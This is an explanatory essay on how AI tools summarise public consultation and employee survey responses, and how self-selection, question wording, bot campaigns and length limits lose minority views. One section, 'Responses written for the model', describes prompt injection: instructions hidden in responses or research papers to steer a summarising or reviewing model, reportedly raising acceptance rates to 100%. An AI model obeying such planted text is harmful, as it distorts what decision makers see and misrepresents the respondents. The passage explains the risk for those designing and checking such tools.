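# Power and information loss when AI summarises a group's opinions for a decision maker

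## What it means to compress a group's opinions

Governments, employers and other large organisations often ask people for written opinions on subjects such as a proposed regulation or working conditions. The answers can run to thousands of pages, and the minister or board making the decision will not read them, so somebody summarises the raw responses (the opinions as people wrote them). Until recently, civil servants, survey analysts and hired consultants did this work. Organisations now give a growing part of it to language models, which are computer programs that learn statistical patterns from very large amounts of text and can then sort, summarise or rewrite text that a user supplies.

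Compressing a group's opinions means turning the raw responses into something far shorter. This may be a list of themes (short labels for points that several responses make), a count of the people who raised each theme, a selection of quotations, a few paragraphs of summary, or some mixture of these. Quite different sets of responses can produce the same output, and a reader who has only the output cannot tell which set it came from.

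Suppose a firm asks its 1,000 employees what they think of merging two shifts into one. 600 employees favour the merger because it would give them more time with their families, and 250 oppose it because they would lose pay. Another 110 take no side and ask for more information. The remaining 40, all maintenance workers, oppose the merger because the outgoing crew tells the incoming crew about machine faults while the shifts overlap, and a merged shift would have no overlap.

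The 40 hold a minority position, which here means a view or a reason that a small share of respondents hold, whatever their demographic group. Their reason is rare, although opposition itself is fairly common in the firm, since 290 people share it.

### Respondents, commissioners and decision makers

The employees in this example are the respondents, the people or organisations whose opinions are collected. The head of human resources is the commissioner, because she orders the summary and sets its question, method and instructions. The board is the decision maker, because it reads the summary and decides about the shifts. A software company may supply the tool and write many of its instructions, but it does so on the commissioner's behalf.

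One person or body can hold two of these roles. A US federal agency that proposes a rule normally collects the public's comments, has them analysed and issues the final rule, so it is both commissioner and decision maker. Respondents can also be decision makers, for example when a trade union summarises its members' views of a pay offer and sends them the summary before they vote.

In other cases, the decision maker is further removed from the people who gave their opinions. The Independent Water Commission, which reviewed the British water sector at the government's request, used an AI tool to sort more than 50,000 responses and then wrote recommendations. The government decided, among other things, to abolish the water regulator Ofwat. According to the UK government's announcement *Ground-breaking use of AI saves taxpayers’ money and delivers greater government efficiency*, the commission's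 team also reviewed the responses from stakeholders in detail by hand. Ministers were at least two steps away from what most members of the public had written, because the tool sorted the responses and the commission interpreted the result.

### Sorting responses, or writing a summary of them

The best-documented government tools sort responses into themes. One of them is Consult, which a team in the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) built for other departments. According to a DSIT record of May 2025, the software sends the answers to one consultation question to a language model in batches, and the model lists the points in each batch. Further steps merge duplicates and make the labels neutral, which produces a fixed list of themes called the codebook. In the last step, theme mapping, the model assigns each response to the themes it expresses, which may be several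 or none. For a consultation on advertising unhealthy food, DSIT gives "freedom of choice" and "making healthy food cheaper" as typical themes. Officials can edit any of the results, which are essentially a table of themes and counts. The invented firm's table might have four rows, with 600, 250, 110 and 40 people in them. But if the codebook has no theme for the handover of faults, the 40 maintenance workers are counted under "other" or "operational concerns", and readers can't tell from the count what they wrote.

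In the other main design, a language model writes the summary directly, without a table. The commissioner's staff give it the responses, or batches of them, with instructions about length and audience. A regional office of the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has a pilot of this kind, which summarises public comments and drafts replies to them, according to the National Law Review's *An Assessment of EPA’s Progress in Deploying Artificial Intelligence in Regulatory Decision-Making* (2026). These summaries tend to have "most" and "some" where a table would have numbers. A summary for the invented firm might read: "Most employees welcome the merger as a chance to spend more time with their families, though some worry about pay and many would like more information." Nothing in that sentence is false, but it doesn't mention the maintenance workers.

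The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) has worked on a much cruder form of sorting, in which a model labels the stance of each comment on a proposed rule. Its parent department, HHS, describes the project in *Using Generative AI for Stance Analysis of Public Comments*. With the labels "support", "oppose" and "neutral", the firm's result would be 600, 290 and 110, and the objections about pay and about faults would be counted together. Bertaglia, Gui and colleagues (2026) used a richer method in *Traceable by Design*, attaching evidence to the themes. They ran 4,322 submissions to the European Commission's call for evidence on a Digital Fairness Act through a language model, and obtained 15,368 topic labels backed by 20,951 word-for-word quotations. A reader who doubts a label can trace it to the paragraph it came from.

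The commissioner has to decide which of these to use, and testing does not settle the choice. Aleksei Turobov and Diane Coyle ran 63 United Nations texts through four ways of using AI to analyse documents and found no technical criterion for choosing among the four, as Leam (2026) reports in *AI archetypes for policy analysis*. Someone has to weigh speed, cost, depth and oversight against each other. The texts were official documents, not letters from the public, but a commissioner with consultation responses to analyse faces the same trade-off.

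### Present use

In late 2026, some governments use these systems, but their use is patchy and only partly visible to outsiders. The UK government has used Consult on responses to the Water Commission, on about 2,000 responses to a Scottish consultation on non-surgical cosmetic procedures, and on 800 responses to a call for evidence on digital inclusion. Use of Consult is not yet routine. The registration notice for *Consult* (2026), published on 22 July, put departments on a waitlist because demand exceeded capacity, and gave 2027 as the date for full rollout. The Department for Transport, which runs around 55 consultations a year, has its own Consultation Analysis Tool, developed with the Alan Turing Institute, a research body. According to Computer Weekly, the evaluation of that tool was published in December 2025. Outside Britain, Canada's industry ministry has used language models to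 analyse responses to its consultation on a national AI strategy.

Use in the United States is harder to describe. *AI Push in Rulemaking Adds New Legal Risks for Federal Agencies* (Lee, 2026) reported that several agencies were using or testing AI to manage public comments by August 2026. Besides the CDC, it names the Department of Transportation, whose plans describe "agentic" AI (software that carries out a series of steps by itself) for sorting comments and detecting their sentiment. A conference abstract, *When “Government-Approved” LLMs Silence Citizen Voices*, says at least ten federal agencies analyse public input with language models, including the Departments of Justice, Agriculture and the Interior.

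Such counts call for some caution because agencies' inventories of AI projects mix working systems with plans. The EPA's 2025 inventory lists 82 numbered items, including some pilots and some retired projects, and the National Law Review article describes the agency's practical adoption as mostly aspirational. A second EPA tool in that inventory, meant to pick out the "substantive material" in comments, was not yet in use.

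Agencies' use of AI can also go unreported. In October 2025 a legal advocacy group sued the Department of Education to find out how much it had relied on AI in rulemaking. The group suspected that the department had used AI to review and answer comments. Skerry (2026) recounts the case in *Don't Believe the Hype*, a memo for the campaign group Public Citizen, which opposes any use of AI in rulemaking. The Administrative Conference of the United States, a federal agency that advises other agencies on procedure, may provide a fuller account. It is studying how agencies process comments, including their use of contractors and AI. Its members are due to consider the resulting recommendations in December 2027 or June 2028, according to Notice & Comment's *ACUS Update* (2026).

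The survey companies Quantum Workplace and Qualtrics sell features that summarise employees' written comments for managers and executives, according to the Society for Human Resource Management's *How Generative AI Is Transforming Engagement Surveys*. Quantum Workplace suggests having a human resources manager generate the summary for senior executives to read, as in the invented firm.

### Volume, cost and delay

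Institutions want to compress opinions partly because they receive so many. Marcum and Paine (2026), in *How Many Comments is a Lot?*, counted the comments published on the US government's main website for rulemaking. The yearly average was about 279,000 between 2008 and 2015, and 1.52 million between 2016 and 2025. Most proposed rules still attract little attention, and a small number of mobilised campaigns account for much of the total, but proposals with thousands of comments, once rare, are becoming more common. An agency cannot easily keep enough staff to handle a surge that may come only once in several years.

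British departments also run around 500 public consultations a year, and analysing one by hand can cost up to £100,000 and take months, according to the project page for *Consult*. The government estimates that analysing them all takes 75,000 days of work and costs £20 million a year, or about 150 days and £40,000 per consultation. *Consult* sorted the Water Commission's 50,000 responses in about two hours for £240, or roughly half a penny each. These figures come from the department that built the tool and wants others to adopt it, and the £240 excludes the cost of development and of the staff who checked the results, but even a large correction would leave a wide gap between the tool and manual analysis.

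Delay also matters to governments, which often work to deadlines. British departments aim to publish their response to a consultation within 12 weeks, but the Department for Transport's consultations often bring in more than 100,000 free-text responses, which took its staff several months to classify. This account comes from Google, which supplied the technology for the department's tool.

An office that could not read everything could read a sample. It might go through every submission from an organisation and one in twenty of the letters from the public. Sampling works well for estimating how many people are for or against a proposal, but badly for finding rare reasons. If the invented firm read 50 responses drawn at random, it would expect two from maintenance workers, and about one time in eight it would draw none. Not every institution had this option. The CDC takes the law to require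 manual review of public comments, and its staff still go through all of them after the software has run, according to HHS's *Use of Natural Language Processing for Topic Modeling to Automate Review*, the CDC's entry for an earlier tool.

The fair comparison for an AI summary is often a tired team, a contractor or a sample, and seldom a patient official who reads every word. A tool that processes every response has a real advantage over a sample. But some of the sampling may just have moved from reading the responses to checking the tool's results. Experts spent 22 hours checking the results for the Water Commission. That is about a second and a half for each of the 50,000 responses, so they are unlikely to have checked more than a fraction of them.

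### Lost information and gained influence

Summarising a group's opinions requires choosing what to keep, even when AI makes the task easier. Beth Simone Noveck, who trains public servants to consult the public, argues in Reboot Democracy's *Democracy's Compression Problem* (August 2026) that every act of compression determines what an institution sees and what disappears. In *Position: AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale*, Enríquez, Pei and Pentland (2026) want language models to take over reading and condensing thousands of contributions, but acknowledge that minority viewpoints are often under-represented in the models' summaries.

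Suppose the firm's board receives a summary that leaves out the handover of faults. Perhaps the question never invited that answer, the codebook had no category for it, or the summary was too short. The loss can matter far more than you would expect for a point raised by only 40 maintenance workers. Marcum and Paine point out that US law on rulemaking does not oblige agencies to consider how many comments they receive, and puts more weight on the substance of distinct arguments. By that standard, the maintenance workers' argument counts for as much as the one made by 600 employees, and it may be the only thing in the responses that the board did not already know.

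Information loss in a summary and a gain in someone's influence over the decision can each occur without the other. A tool may accidentally leave out the maintenance workers' opinions, to nobody's advantage and without anyone noticing. Or the head of human resources may want the merger, and may ask employees only what they would like about a single shift. The summary could then reflect the raw responses perfectly, and comparing the two texts would not reveal her influence, because she had exerted it through her choice of question before anyone responded.

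## Who answers, and what they are asked

Before a language model reads any responses, the commissioner has chosen the questions and the people to invite, and many of those people have decided not to reply. Even a perfect summariser could not recover an opinion that nobody sent, or one that the questionnaire gave people no way to express.

### The people who choose to answer

Anyone may reply to a typical public consultation, so the respondents select themselves. In a random sample, the researcher selects people, each with a known chance of being chosen. People who stand to lose from a proposal are more likely to respond to a consultation than people who mildly like it. People are also more likely to respond if they have spare time or belong to an organisation that tells them about the consultation. A view held by most respondents may therefore not be held by most people.

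Suppose that answering is voluntary in the invented firm, where 600 employees favour the merged shift, 290 oppose it and 110 want more information. The opponents have the most at stake, and 80% of them reply, compared with 20% of everyone else. The firm receives 232 responses against the merged shift, 120 in favour and 22 asking for more information. So 62% of respondents oppose it, though only 29% of employees do. A summary saying "most respondents are opposed" would be accurate, but the board would be wrong to conclude that most employees are. A firm ten times the size with the same response rates would receive more responses but get the same 62%.

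Pollsters use weighting to partly correct for uneven response rates. If night staff make up 30% of the workforce but 10% of the respondents, the analyst counts each of their answers three times. This works only if the night staff who replied think like those who did not. In the example they don't, because opponents in every department are more likely to reply.

The UK government's consultation on smoking and youth vaping, which ran from October to December 2023, shows how far respondents can differ from the public. According to *Creating a smokefree generation and tackling youth vaping consultation* (2024), people aged 35 to 54 made up about 48% of the individuals who answered, against 26% of the population. Only 248 individuals, or 0.9%, were aged 13 to 17, although the consultation was partly about vaping among teenagers.

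How much self-selection matters depends on whether the decision maker wants to count opinions or find reasons. A practitioner's blog post, Consultation Guru's *AI can hear what is said. But who is it listening to …?* (2026), points out that better analysis cannot make an unrepresentative group representative, but also that one person's insight has sometimes been enough to swing an argument. Self-selection makes a count unreliable, but it can help a search for reasons, because people with unusual knowledge have a motive to come forward. The maintenance workers who know about the handover of faults would probably reply, unless they kept quiet for fear of the consequences, as some employees do.

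### The wording of the question

Survey researchers measure the effect of wording with split-sample experiments. They divide a sample at random and ask each half a different version of the question. Since the halves differ only by chance, a large gap between their answers must come from the wording.

In the best-known case, from 1940, the American pollster Elmo Roper asked half of a sample whether the United States should "allow" public speeches against democracy, and 62% said it should not. He asked the other half whether it should "forbid" them, and only 46% said it should. Not allowing a speech is the same as forbidding it, yet the gap was 16 percentage points. Howard Schuman and Stanley Presser repeated the experiment in the 1970s for their book *Questions and Answers in Attitude Surveys* (1981). Americans had become more tolerant of such speeches by then, but a large gap remained. Hans-Jürgen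 Hippler and Norbert Schwarz later suggested that the gap arises because people without strong feelings tend to say no to both versions, since forbidding and allowing both sound drastic.

A list of answers can have a much bigger effect than a single verb. Schuman and Jacqueline Scott (1987) asked some Americans to name, in their own words, the most important problem facing the country. About 2% named the energy shortage, the quality of public schools, legalised abortion or pollution. When other respondents heard those four problems as a list and were told they could name a different one, 60% chose one of the four. An "other" box at the end of a questionnaire therefore probably does less to free respondents from the listed answers than its designers hope.

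Open questions have the opposite weakness. When Schuman and Scott asked people to name important events of the previous half-century, fewer than 2% mentioned the invention of the computer, but about 30% chose it when it was on a list. Apparently the word "event" made people think of wars and assassinations. Any count of themes in free text therefore measures what came to people's minds, not what they would endorse. Only 40 employees in the invented firm mention the handover of faults, but a direct question might find 500 who agree that it is a serious problem.

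Live consultations have similar problems. In 2026 the European Commission asked people whether they agreed that society benefits from policies that protect the public from tobacco, nicotine and other people's smoke or vapour. Of 41,693 respondents, 55.1% disagreed or partly disagreed. Peter Beckett says in *A story of two consultations* that he was one of them, although he supports advertising bans and plain packaging for cigarettes. He objected to restrictions on the nicotine products that had helped him stop smoking, and the question did not let him support some policies and oppose others. Beckett writes for Clearing the Air, a website that promotes alternatives to cigarettes, and he can't know how many of the 55% shared his reasons. But the question is flawed whether or not he is right about nicotine. Critics of Canada's consultation on AI also complained that its questions were slanted.

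### Answers without a settled opinion

Some people answer a question without having thought about it before. The political scientist Philip Converse found signs of this in the answers that the same Americans gave to the same survey questions in 1956, 1958 and 1960. He reported in 1964 that, on a typical issue, only about 13 people in 20 took the same side in successive interviews. If everyone had tossed a coin, 10 in 20 would have. The 1956 answers also predicted the 1960 answers about as well as they predicted the 1958 answers, whereas they would have predicted the later ones less well if people had been gradually changing their minds. Converse concluded that a minority held firm opinions and the rest answered almost at random. On whether government should leave housing and electric power to private business, he estimated that less than 20% of the sample held firm opinions.

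Schuman and Presser tested for the same thing by asking about the Agricultural Trade Act of 1978, a bill that hardly anyone could have heard of. About 30% of respondents gave an opinion. When the interviewer explicitly offered the option of having no opinion, the share fell to about 10%.

Christopher Achen objected in 1975 that Converse had blamed the public for inconsistent answers that were caused by vague questions. A person with steady views may answer a vague question differently each time because it is unclear which of those views it concerns. On either account, a single answer is weak evidence of a considered position.

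People who volunteer for a consultation probably have firmer views on its main proposal than people a pollster phones, but their views on the details may be no firmer. The vaping consultation had 27 boxes for written comments and covered details such as the text of shop notices. One question was whether shops and manufacturers should have at least six months to prepare for restrictions on disposable vapes. Some of those who disagreed wrote that the period should be much longer, so they had apparently misread the question. Officials could notice this because they had the written comments as well as the ticked answers. The percentages combine these respondents with people who wanted the restrictions at once.

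### Bourdieu's objection

The French sociologist Pierre Bourdieu went further in a 1972 lecture, later published as *Public Opinion Does Not Exist*. He argued that polling assumes that everybody can have an opinion, that all opinions carry equal weight and that people agree on which questions deserve asking. The third assumption fails, in his account, because pollsters take their questions from the politicians and institutions who need answers, and so impose problems on people who had never considered them. He pointed out that French pollsters had asked fewer than 20 questions about education between 1960 and 1968, and more than 200 after the student revolt of May 1968 had made it a problem for the government. The published percentages often excluded people who declined to answer, which made it look as though the public had accepted the question.

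In the invented firm, the maintenance crew may think the plant's real problem is a shortage of spare parts, but the summary will be about shifts if that is all management asks about.

Defenders of polling answered Bourdieu in several ways. The political scientist Alain Lancelot replied that elections rest on the same assumptions, since they put one question to everybody and count all answers equally, so the objection would also discredit universal suffrage. Sidney Verba argued in 1995 that a random sample represents citizens more equally than almost any other channel, because educated and well-off people dominate the channels that rely on people choosing to take part. Schuman and Presser's work offers a more practical reply, which is that researchers can detect an imposed question by testing other wordings, letting people say they have no opinion, and asking an open question before writing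 a closed one.

These are good defences of polls, but they mostly don't apply to consultations, which have no random sample and seldom test different wordings. Consultations do, however, let people comment in free text, where they can reject the question. When asked about the wording of shop notices, some respondents to the vaping consultation used the comment box to attack the underlying change in the age of sale, and the government's report mentions this. A language model that sorts comments strictly by question could easily treat such objections as irrelevant.

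### False and mass-produced responses

A summary can also include opinions that no member of the public held. The vaping consultation received 118,756 responses. The health department attributed 90,835 of them (76%) to bots, programs that fill in forms automatically, and analysed the remaining 27,921. Nason Maani of the University of Edinburgh and Anna Gilmore of the University of Bath examined the episode in *Tobacco Control*. Almost all the bot responses concerned a single question, on restricting the sale of disposable vapes, according to the University of Bath's *Study documents attempt at large-scale bot interference in a public health consultation* (2026).

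Counting the bots' responses would have reversed the result. Bot Mutiny's *UK Disposable Vapes Consultation* (2026) reports the study's finding that 81.3% of all responses appeared to oppose the restrictions, while 79.6% of the valid responses supported them. The bots ticked boxes but wrote no comments, so a tool that summarised the written answers would have missed the attack, and the attack would not have changed its output.

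Maani and Gilmore could not check the department's classification, because the department refused their requests for the full data and did not disclose its exact methods. They also could not tell who had sent the responses. The study does not identify the technology used, and although the press described the senders as AI bots, ticking three boxes 90,000 times does not require a language model. The department's published reasons are still fairly convincing. It found responses that nobody could have produced by completing the form by hand, many of them duplicates that arrived at high speed from a few internet addresses.

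The campaign over the EU's tobacco rules was subtler. The Commission invited free-text comments alongside its questionnaire and received more than 80,000. Two Dutch news organisations, Pointer and NOS, put over 65,000 of them through software that estimates whether a text is AI-written, and judged 35% of those very likely to be entirely AI-written, according to NL Times' *Most Dutch EU tobacco rule submissions were generated by a tobacco company's AI tool* (2026). The journalists linked 370 of the Dutch responses with high confidence to a tool from the tobacco company Philip Morris International. Users answered questions about their habits and picked the aspects they cared about, and the tool wrote a letter in the first person. Eleven of the 12 aspects led to arguments against stricter rules. In the journalists' tests, the tool often added arguments that the user had not selected. *Philip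 Morris used AI to flood the European tobacco consultation* (2026), from the French campaign group the National Committee Against Smoking, reports at least 50 such cases.

*Philip Morris rejects press claims it ‘rigged’ the EU tobacco consultation* (Torbidoni, 2026) reports the company's defence that users could edit the text and decide whether to send it. This defence has some merit. Most of the 370 were probably real people who disliked the proposals, and a count of opponents that included them might be about right. A list of their reasons would be far less reliable, because a company had written many of them and a summariser would count them as points that hundreds of people had reached independently. This also weakens one of Beckett's arguments. Clearing the Air's analysis of the same free-text exercise found that 88% opposed restrictions on nicotine pouches and snus (a tobacco placed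 under the lip), but only 20% opposed restrictions on cigarettes. Philip Morris campaigns for different rules for different products, so nobody can say how much of that pattern came from the public.

### Filters that catch real people

Deleting suspicious responses can also remove real campaigns, which often look suspicious. If the 40 maintenance workers agreed on a text and each sent it from the workshop's only computer during the same lunch break, the firm would receive 40 identical responses in quick succession from one internet address. A crude filter based on the signs that exposed the vaping bots would remove all 40, and with them the only mention of machine faults.

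Large campaigns raise the same problem. An earlier British consultation, on plain cigarette packaging, drew 668,433 responses, of which 665,989 came from campaigns. A 2021 EU consultation on corporate governance received 473,461. According to an analysis by Clearing the Air, cited in The Critic's *Disengaging from the stakeholders*, 99.9% of these came through copy-and-paste forms that large charities and pressure groups had set up. Deleting every copied text would have removed nearly all the responses to both consultations. But copied text can also hide the interests of whoever supplied it. *Quarter of submissions from vape users to Australian inquiry parrot text* (Davey, 2023) reports that 26% of individual responses to a consultation on vaping reforms contained text from a template supplied by the tobacco and vaping industry.

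Filtering by vocabulary works even less well. After an EU consultation on tobacco tax drew 18,480 mostly hostile responses, the consultancy Impact Unfiltered pointed to thousands that used supposed industry terms such as "harm reduction" and "illicit trade". Clearing the Air counted fewer than 1,500 uses of each and found no sign of bots, according to The Critic, whose article openly sides with the vapers. Public health researchers had also used "harm reduction" for decades. But genuine and fraudulent campaigns can run at the same time on the same side, and the Commission had other grounds for suspicion, including what it believed were fake submissions in the names of public health experts, according to Tobacco Reporter's *EU Suspects ‘Coordinated’ Interference in Tobacco Tax Feedback*.

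The Consultation Institute's *AI in Public Consultation* asks where to set the threshold for flagging fake grassroots support without discouraging genuine mobilisation. It gives no figure, and there probably isn't a good one. Language models make the choice harder because they can word every copy of a letter differently, so a search for duplicates misses them. A commissioner can avoid some of the damage from a badly set threshold by labelling responses instead of deleting them, listing a campaign's argument once and reporting separately how many people sent it. The British health department did something close to this with the 307 respondents who declared links to the tobacco industry. It summarised their views separately but disregarded them when deciding the policy. That approach depends on people declaring their links honestly.

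### Responses written for the model

Respondents can also write to influence the summarising model. The model receives both the responses and the commissioner's instructions as text and does not always distinguish them, so a sentence in a response that looks like an instruction may change the summary. Security researchers call this prompt injection.

The clearest measurements of how planted instructions affect a model come from academic peer review, where some reviewers paste manuscripts into a language model. In July 2025 the newspaper Nikkei found hidden instructions to AI reviewers, such as a demand for praise, in 17 research papers from 14 institutions. Janis Keuper then tested such instructions and found that simple versions could raise a model's acceptance rate to as much as 100%, although many of the models already recommended accepting more than 95% of papers. A single planted sentence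 might have little effect on a summary of thousands of responses. But a tool such as *Consult* draws up its themes from batches of responses, so an instruction that worked could distort the list of themes for its batch.

Officials can search for concealed instructions, but they will find it harder to spot a respondent who has learned what the models tend to pick up. In 2025, Gadi Evron and Bruce Schneier described people in meetings phrasing their remarks so that the AI note-taker would include them. A consultation response written that way need not contain anything false or hidden, so an official would have trouble telling it from one that is just clearly written.

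## What any short summary must leave out

Suppose all 1,000 employees at the invented firm answer a fair question and nobody sends a fake response. The summary still has to be short, so the person or language model writing it has to leave things out. How much the omissions matter depends on what the summary is for.

### Estimating support and collecting reasons

Leaving out the 40 maintenance workers, who are 4% of the firm, does little harm if the board wants to count opinions. Opposition to the merged shift appears to be 25% instead of 29%, which would hardly change the board's view of how popular the shift is. But if the board wants reasons it had not thought of, this may be the worst omission the summary could make.

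Public bodies often say they want reasons. The EPA tells the public that commenting is not voting, and that one well-supported comment may carry more weight than a thousand form letters. Hywel Dda University Health Board in Wales likewise says in *The nature of public consultation* that consultations are not referendums.

Respondents often see a consultation differently from the officials who run it. *Better consultations, better evidence* (Colson and Geeson, 2017) reports interviews with 11 civil servants, one contractor and ten outside stakeholders, carried out for the British medicines regulator. The stakeholders tended to treat a consultation as a democratic exercise, and sometimes as a petition. The civil servants wanted evidence, and some read the standard text of a campaign letter once, then only counted the copies. The study is small and covers mainly health officials, but it helps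 explain why respondents complain that their points disappear.

An office can want to know both the common views and the rare ones. The consultation tool described in the Department for Transport's *AI Consultation Analysis Tool (CAT) v1.0 Evaluation* (2025) produces a list of main themes and a separate list of "golden insights", points that few people raise but that matter for policy. Across 32 questions from four live exercises, officials ended up with 480 main themes and 749 golden insights. By the department's count, then, most of the distinct points worth keeping were rare.

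The boundary between the two lists is partly a convention. The department's worked example, which calculates how many responses officials should check by hand, assumes that a main theme appears in at least 5% of responses, a figure suggested by the research company Savanta. The department says its results are sensitive to this assumption. The handover of faults, at 4%, would fall just below that threshold.

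### A limited number of points

If the board will read only *k* points, and each point must stand for an equal share of the *n* respondents, then each point stands for *n*/*k* people. With 1,000 employees and five points, each point stands for 200 people.

*Generative Social Choice* (Fish, Gölz and colleagues, 2023) uses this number as a threshold for turning free-text opinions into a short list of statements. A group deserves a statement if it has at least *n*/*k* members and one statement would suit them all well. The list breaks this rule if it matches every member of such a group with a statement that suits them less well than that one. *Local Connectivity in Centroid Clustering* (2020) describes the same rule for sorting data into *k* clusters, where any *n*/*k* data points that are all closer to the same new centre than to their current centres should get their own cluster.

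A five-point summary cannot guarantee a point for every group as small as 40. The firm of 1,000 could contain 25 such groups, each with its own reason, and five points would cover only five of them. Guaranteeing a point for every possible group of 40 therefore takes 25 points, and guaranteeing one for every individual takes 1,000, which is too many for a summary.

This threshold is what a summariser can guarantee before reading any responses. The firm's employees gave only four reasons, so five points could cover them all at one point each. But if points are allotted in proportion to the number of people, the 600 supporters take three points, and 200 of the 250 people worried about pay take a fourth. The other 50 share the last point with the 110 who want more information and the 40 maintenance workers. That point will probably say that employees want more information, since that suits most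 of the people sharing it, and the maintenance workers' reason will be left out. The rule that Fish and colleagues propose would allow the summariser to give that point to the maintenance workers, but does not require it.

*Generative Social Choice* (2025), a follow-up paper with the same main title, gives a reason to allot more space to views that more people hold: a list with one statement for a proposal and one against it can badly mislead readers if far more people hold one view than the other. This objection is good when readers have to judge support from the space each view receives, but much weaker if the summary prints the number of supporters (600, 250, 110 and 40) beside the four reasons.

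Giving large groups several places can also take places from other people. *The Price of Justified Representation* (2021) studies this loss in committee elections, where a voter counts as covered if the committee includes at least one candidate they approve of. Even under a strict rule that reserves several seats for large groups, some committee that satisfies the rule always covers at least three quarters as many voters as is possible without it. In a firm of 1,000, that could still leave 250 people uncovered, including all 40 maintenance workers.

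### Average fit and small groups

What a summary leaves out also depends on the summariser's goal. Suppose the board will read four points, three of which already cover family time, pay and the request for information. Each employee gets a score from 0 to 1 for how well the closest point captures their opinion. The general point about family time scores 0.8 for each of the 600 supporters, because it doesn't distinguish those who want to take their children to school from those who want to be at home in the evening.

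The summariser could use the fourth place to split family time into those two versions, which would raise the score by 0.2 for each of 600 people, a total gain of 120. Mentioning the handover of faults instead would raise the score from 0 to 1 for 40 people, a total gain of 40. A summariser that maximises average fit will therefore split the majority's view and leave out the safety point.

| Measure | Family time split in two | Handover of faults included |
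|---|---|---|
| Average fit | 0.96 | 0.88 |
| Employees scoring 0.8 or more | 960 | 1,000 |
| Lowest score | 0 | 0.8 |

The last two rows of the table measure coverage, the degree to which a given person's opinion can be found in the summary. The summary with the safety point is better on both. The other summary can still be chosen without anyone disliking the maintenance workers, because a manager who asks for the summary that best reflects employees' views overall is asking for something close to the highest average, whether a colleague or a language model writes it. Researchers have since measured gaps of this kind in summaries written by models.

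The same problem occurs in *k*-means, a standard method that sorts data into *k* clusters to minimise the average squared distance from each point to its cluster's centre. *Socially Fair k-Means Clustering* (2020) gives an example with two groups of people and two centres, where *k*-means puts both centres near one group and serves the other worse. The paper proposes calculating the average squared distance separately for each group and minimising the larger one. An analyst could do this for day staff and night staff. But the method requires knowing who belongs to each group, and before reading the responses, nobody knows which employees will mention machine faults.

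Methods based on the *n*/*k* threshold do not need such a list, because they protect any group that is large enough, but their overall fit can be poor. *Proportionally Fair Clustering* (2019) gives an algorithm that approximately meets the entitlement and keeps the total distance to at most eight times the lowest total that an exactly proportional clustering could achieve. This is a loose, worst-case guarantee, and results on ordinary data may be much better. With four points, a group in the firm would still need 250 members to qualify for protection.

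### How error is counted

Rate-distortion theory, the part of information theory about imperfect compression, describes the same trade-off in general terms. The rate is the length of the compressed version, and the distortion is a numerical measure of its error. For any acceptable level of error, the theory gives a minimum length.

Arda and Yener (2025), in *A Rate-Distortion Framework for Summarization*, proved that such a limit applies to summaries, whoever or whatever writes them. Their toy example has four equally likely texts, each four digits long, and a table of penalties for summarising each text in various ways. When summaries were limited to one digit, the lowest possible average penalty was 0.75. Allowing two digits cut it to 0.25, and allowing three cut it to zero.

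These numbers depend entirely on the table of penalties, and for real text someone has to choose the equivalent. *Document Understanding, Measurement, and Manipulation Using Category Theory* (2025) measures the share of a set of questions that a summary fails to answer. Suppose the questions about the firm are how many employees favour the merger and what they like about it. A summary that omits the maintenance workers can answer both. If someone adds a question about whether the merger could make the machines less reliable, the same summary leaves one of the three unanswered. *Rate-distortion Assessment for Hierarchical Content Summarization* (2026) compares the error of actual summaries with the theoretical minimum for their length. An analyst can then separate the losses forced by the length from those a better summariser would have avoided, but only after someone has chosen the questions.

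Compression that minimises squared error, the measure that *k*-means uses, represents rare points particularly poorly. Arda and Yener apply this measure to real texts by having a language model turn each text into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and assuming that these numbers follow a bell curve. The best possible compression then keeps some information about the components of meaning that vary from text to text by more than a cutoff, and none about the others.

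In a rough version for the firm, each response scores 1 if it gives a particular reason and 0 if it does not. If a share *p* of employees give the reason, the variance of the score is *p*(1 − *p*). This is 0.24 for family time, 0.19 for pay, 0.10 for wanting information and 0.04 for the handover of faults. With a cutoff of 0.05, the handover gets no space. Ones and zeros do not follow a bell curve, so this only illustrates the mechanism. If the board decides that an error about machine faults is 100 times as bad as an error about anything else, the 0.04 becomes 4 and the handover gets space first, although the responses and the length of the summary have not changed.

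*An information theoretic model for summarization, and some basic results* (2019) argues that a theory of summaries has to account for how important information is, as well as how likely it is. The paper also notes that a summary, unlike a compressed computer file, is not expanded again before use. The decision maker therefore has to work with the text as it stands.

Someone therefore has to decide what is important, and the board cannot easily judge the importance of facts it has never heard of. It cannot ask for special attention to the handover of faults if it does not know the handover happens. It can only give a general instruction, such as to include any risk to people or machines, however few employees mention it.

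### Intensity and conditions

A table of themes can include every reason and still lose much of what people wrote. The Department for Transport tested its tool on data that record only whether each theme is present in a response. Coded this way, an employee who would slightly miss the overtime and one who could no longer pay the rent would each add one to the count for "loss of pay".

It is debatable whether a decision maker should want to know how strongly people feel. The communications staff Colson and Geeson describe wanted to know who felt strongly so they could plan announcements, while the economists were wary of strong views as a possible sign of bias. In the firm, though, the difference between a minor annoyance and unpaid rent is a fact about the merger's effects, which the board would presumably want to know.

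Conditions matter more often. Suppose 150 of the 600 supporters wrote that they would accept the merged shift only if it ended by six o'clock. The table still counts all 600 as in favour. If the board then chooses a shift that ends at eight, only 450 people support it, less than half of the firm, and the board cannot see this from the table. The summariser could add a theme for the six o'clock condition, but that takes up a place, and other employees may have set other conditions. The civil servants in Colson and Geeson's study said they particularly valued responses with ideas for improving a proposal or reducing its harm. These often take the form "yes, if" or "no, unless", so counting people only as for or against removes some of what officials find most useful.

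### The discursive dilemma

Counts also separate judgments that a respondent had connected. Suppose the firm asks 300 employees about a new plan for the factory floor. They all agree that the firm should adopt the plan only if it is both safe and fair, but three groups of 100 disagree about whether it is.

| | Is it safe? | Is it fair? | Should the firm adopt it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| First 100 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
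| Second 100 | Yes | No | No |
| Third 100 | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

All the employees agree that the plan should go ahead if it is both safe and fair. Two thirds think it is safe, two thirds think it is fair, and two thirds reject it. Each employee's views are consistent, but the three majority views together contradict the rule they all accept. A board that saw only the counts for safety and fairness would probably conclude that the employees wanted the plan.

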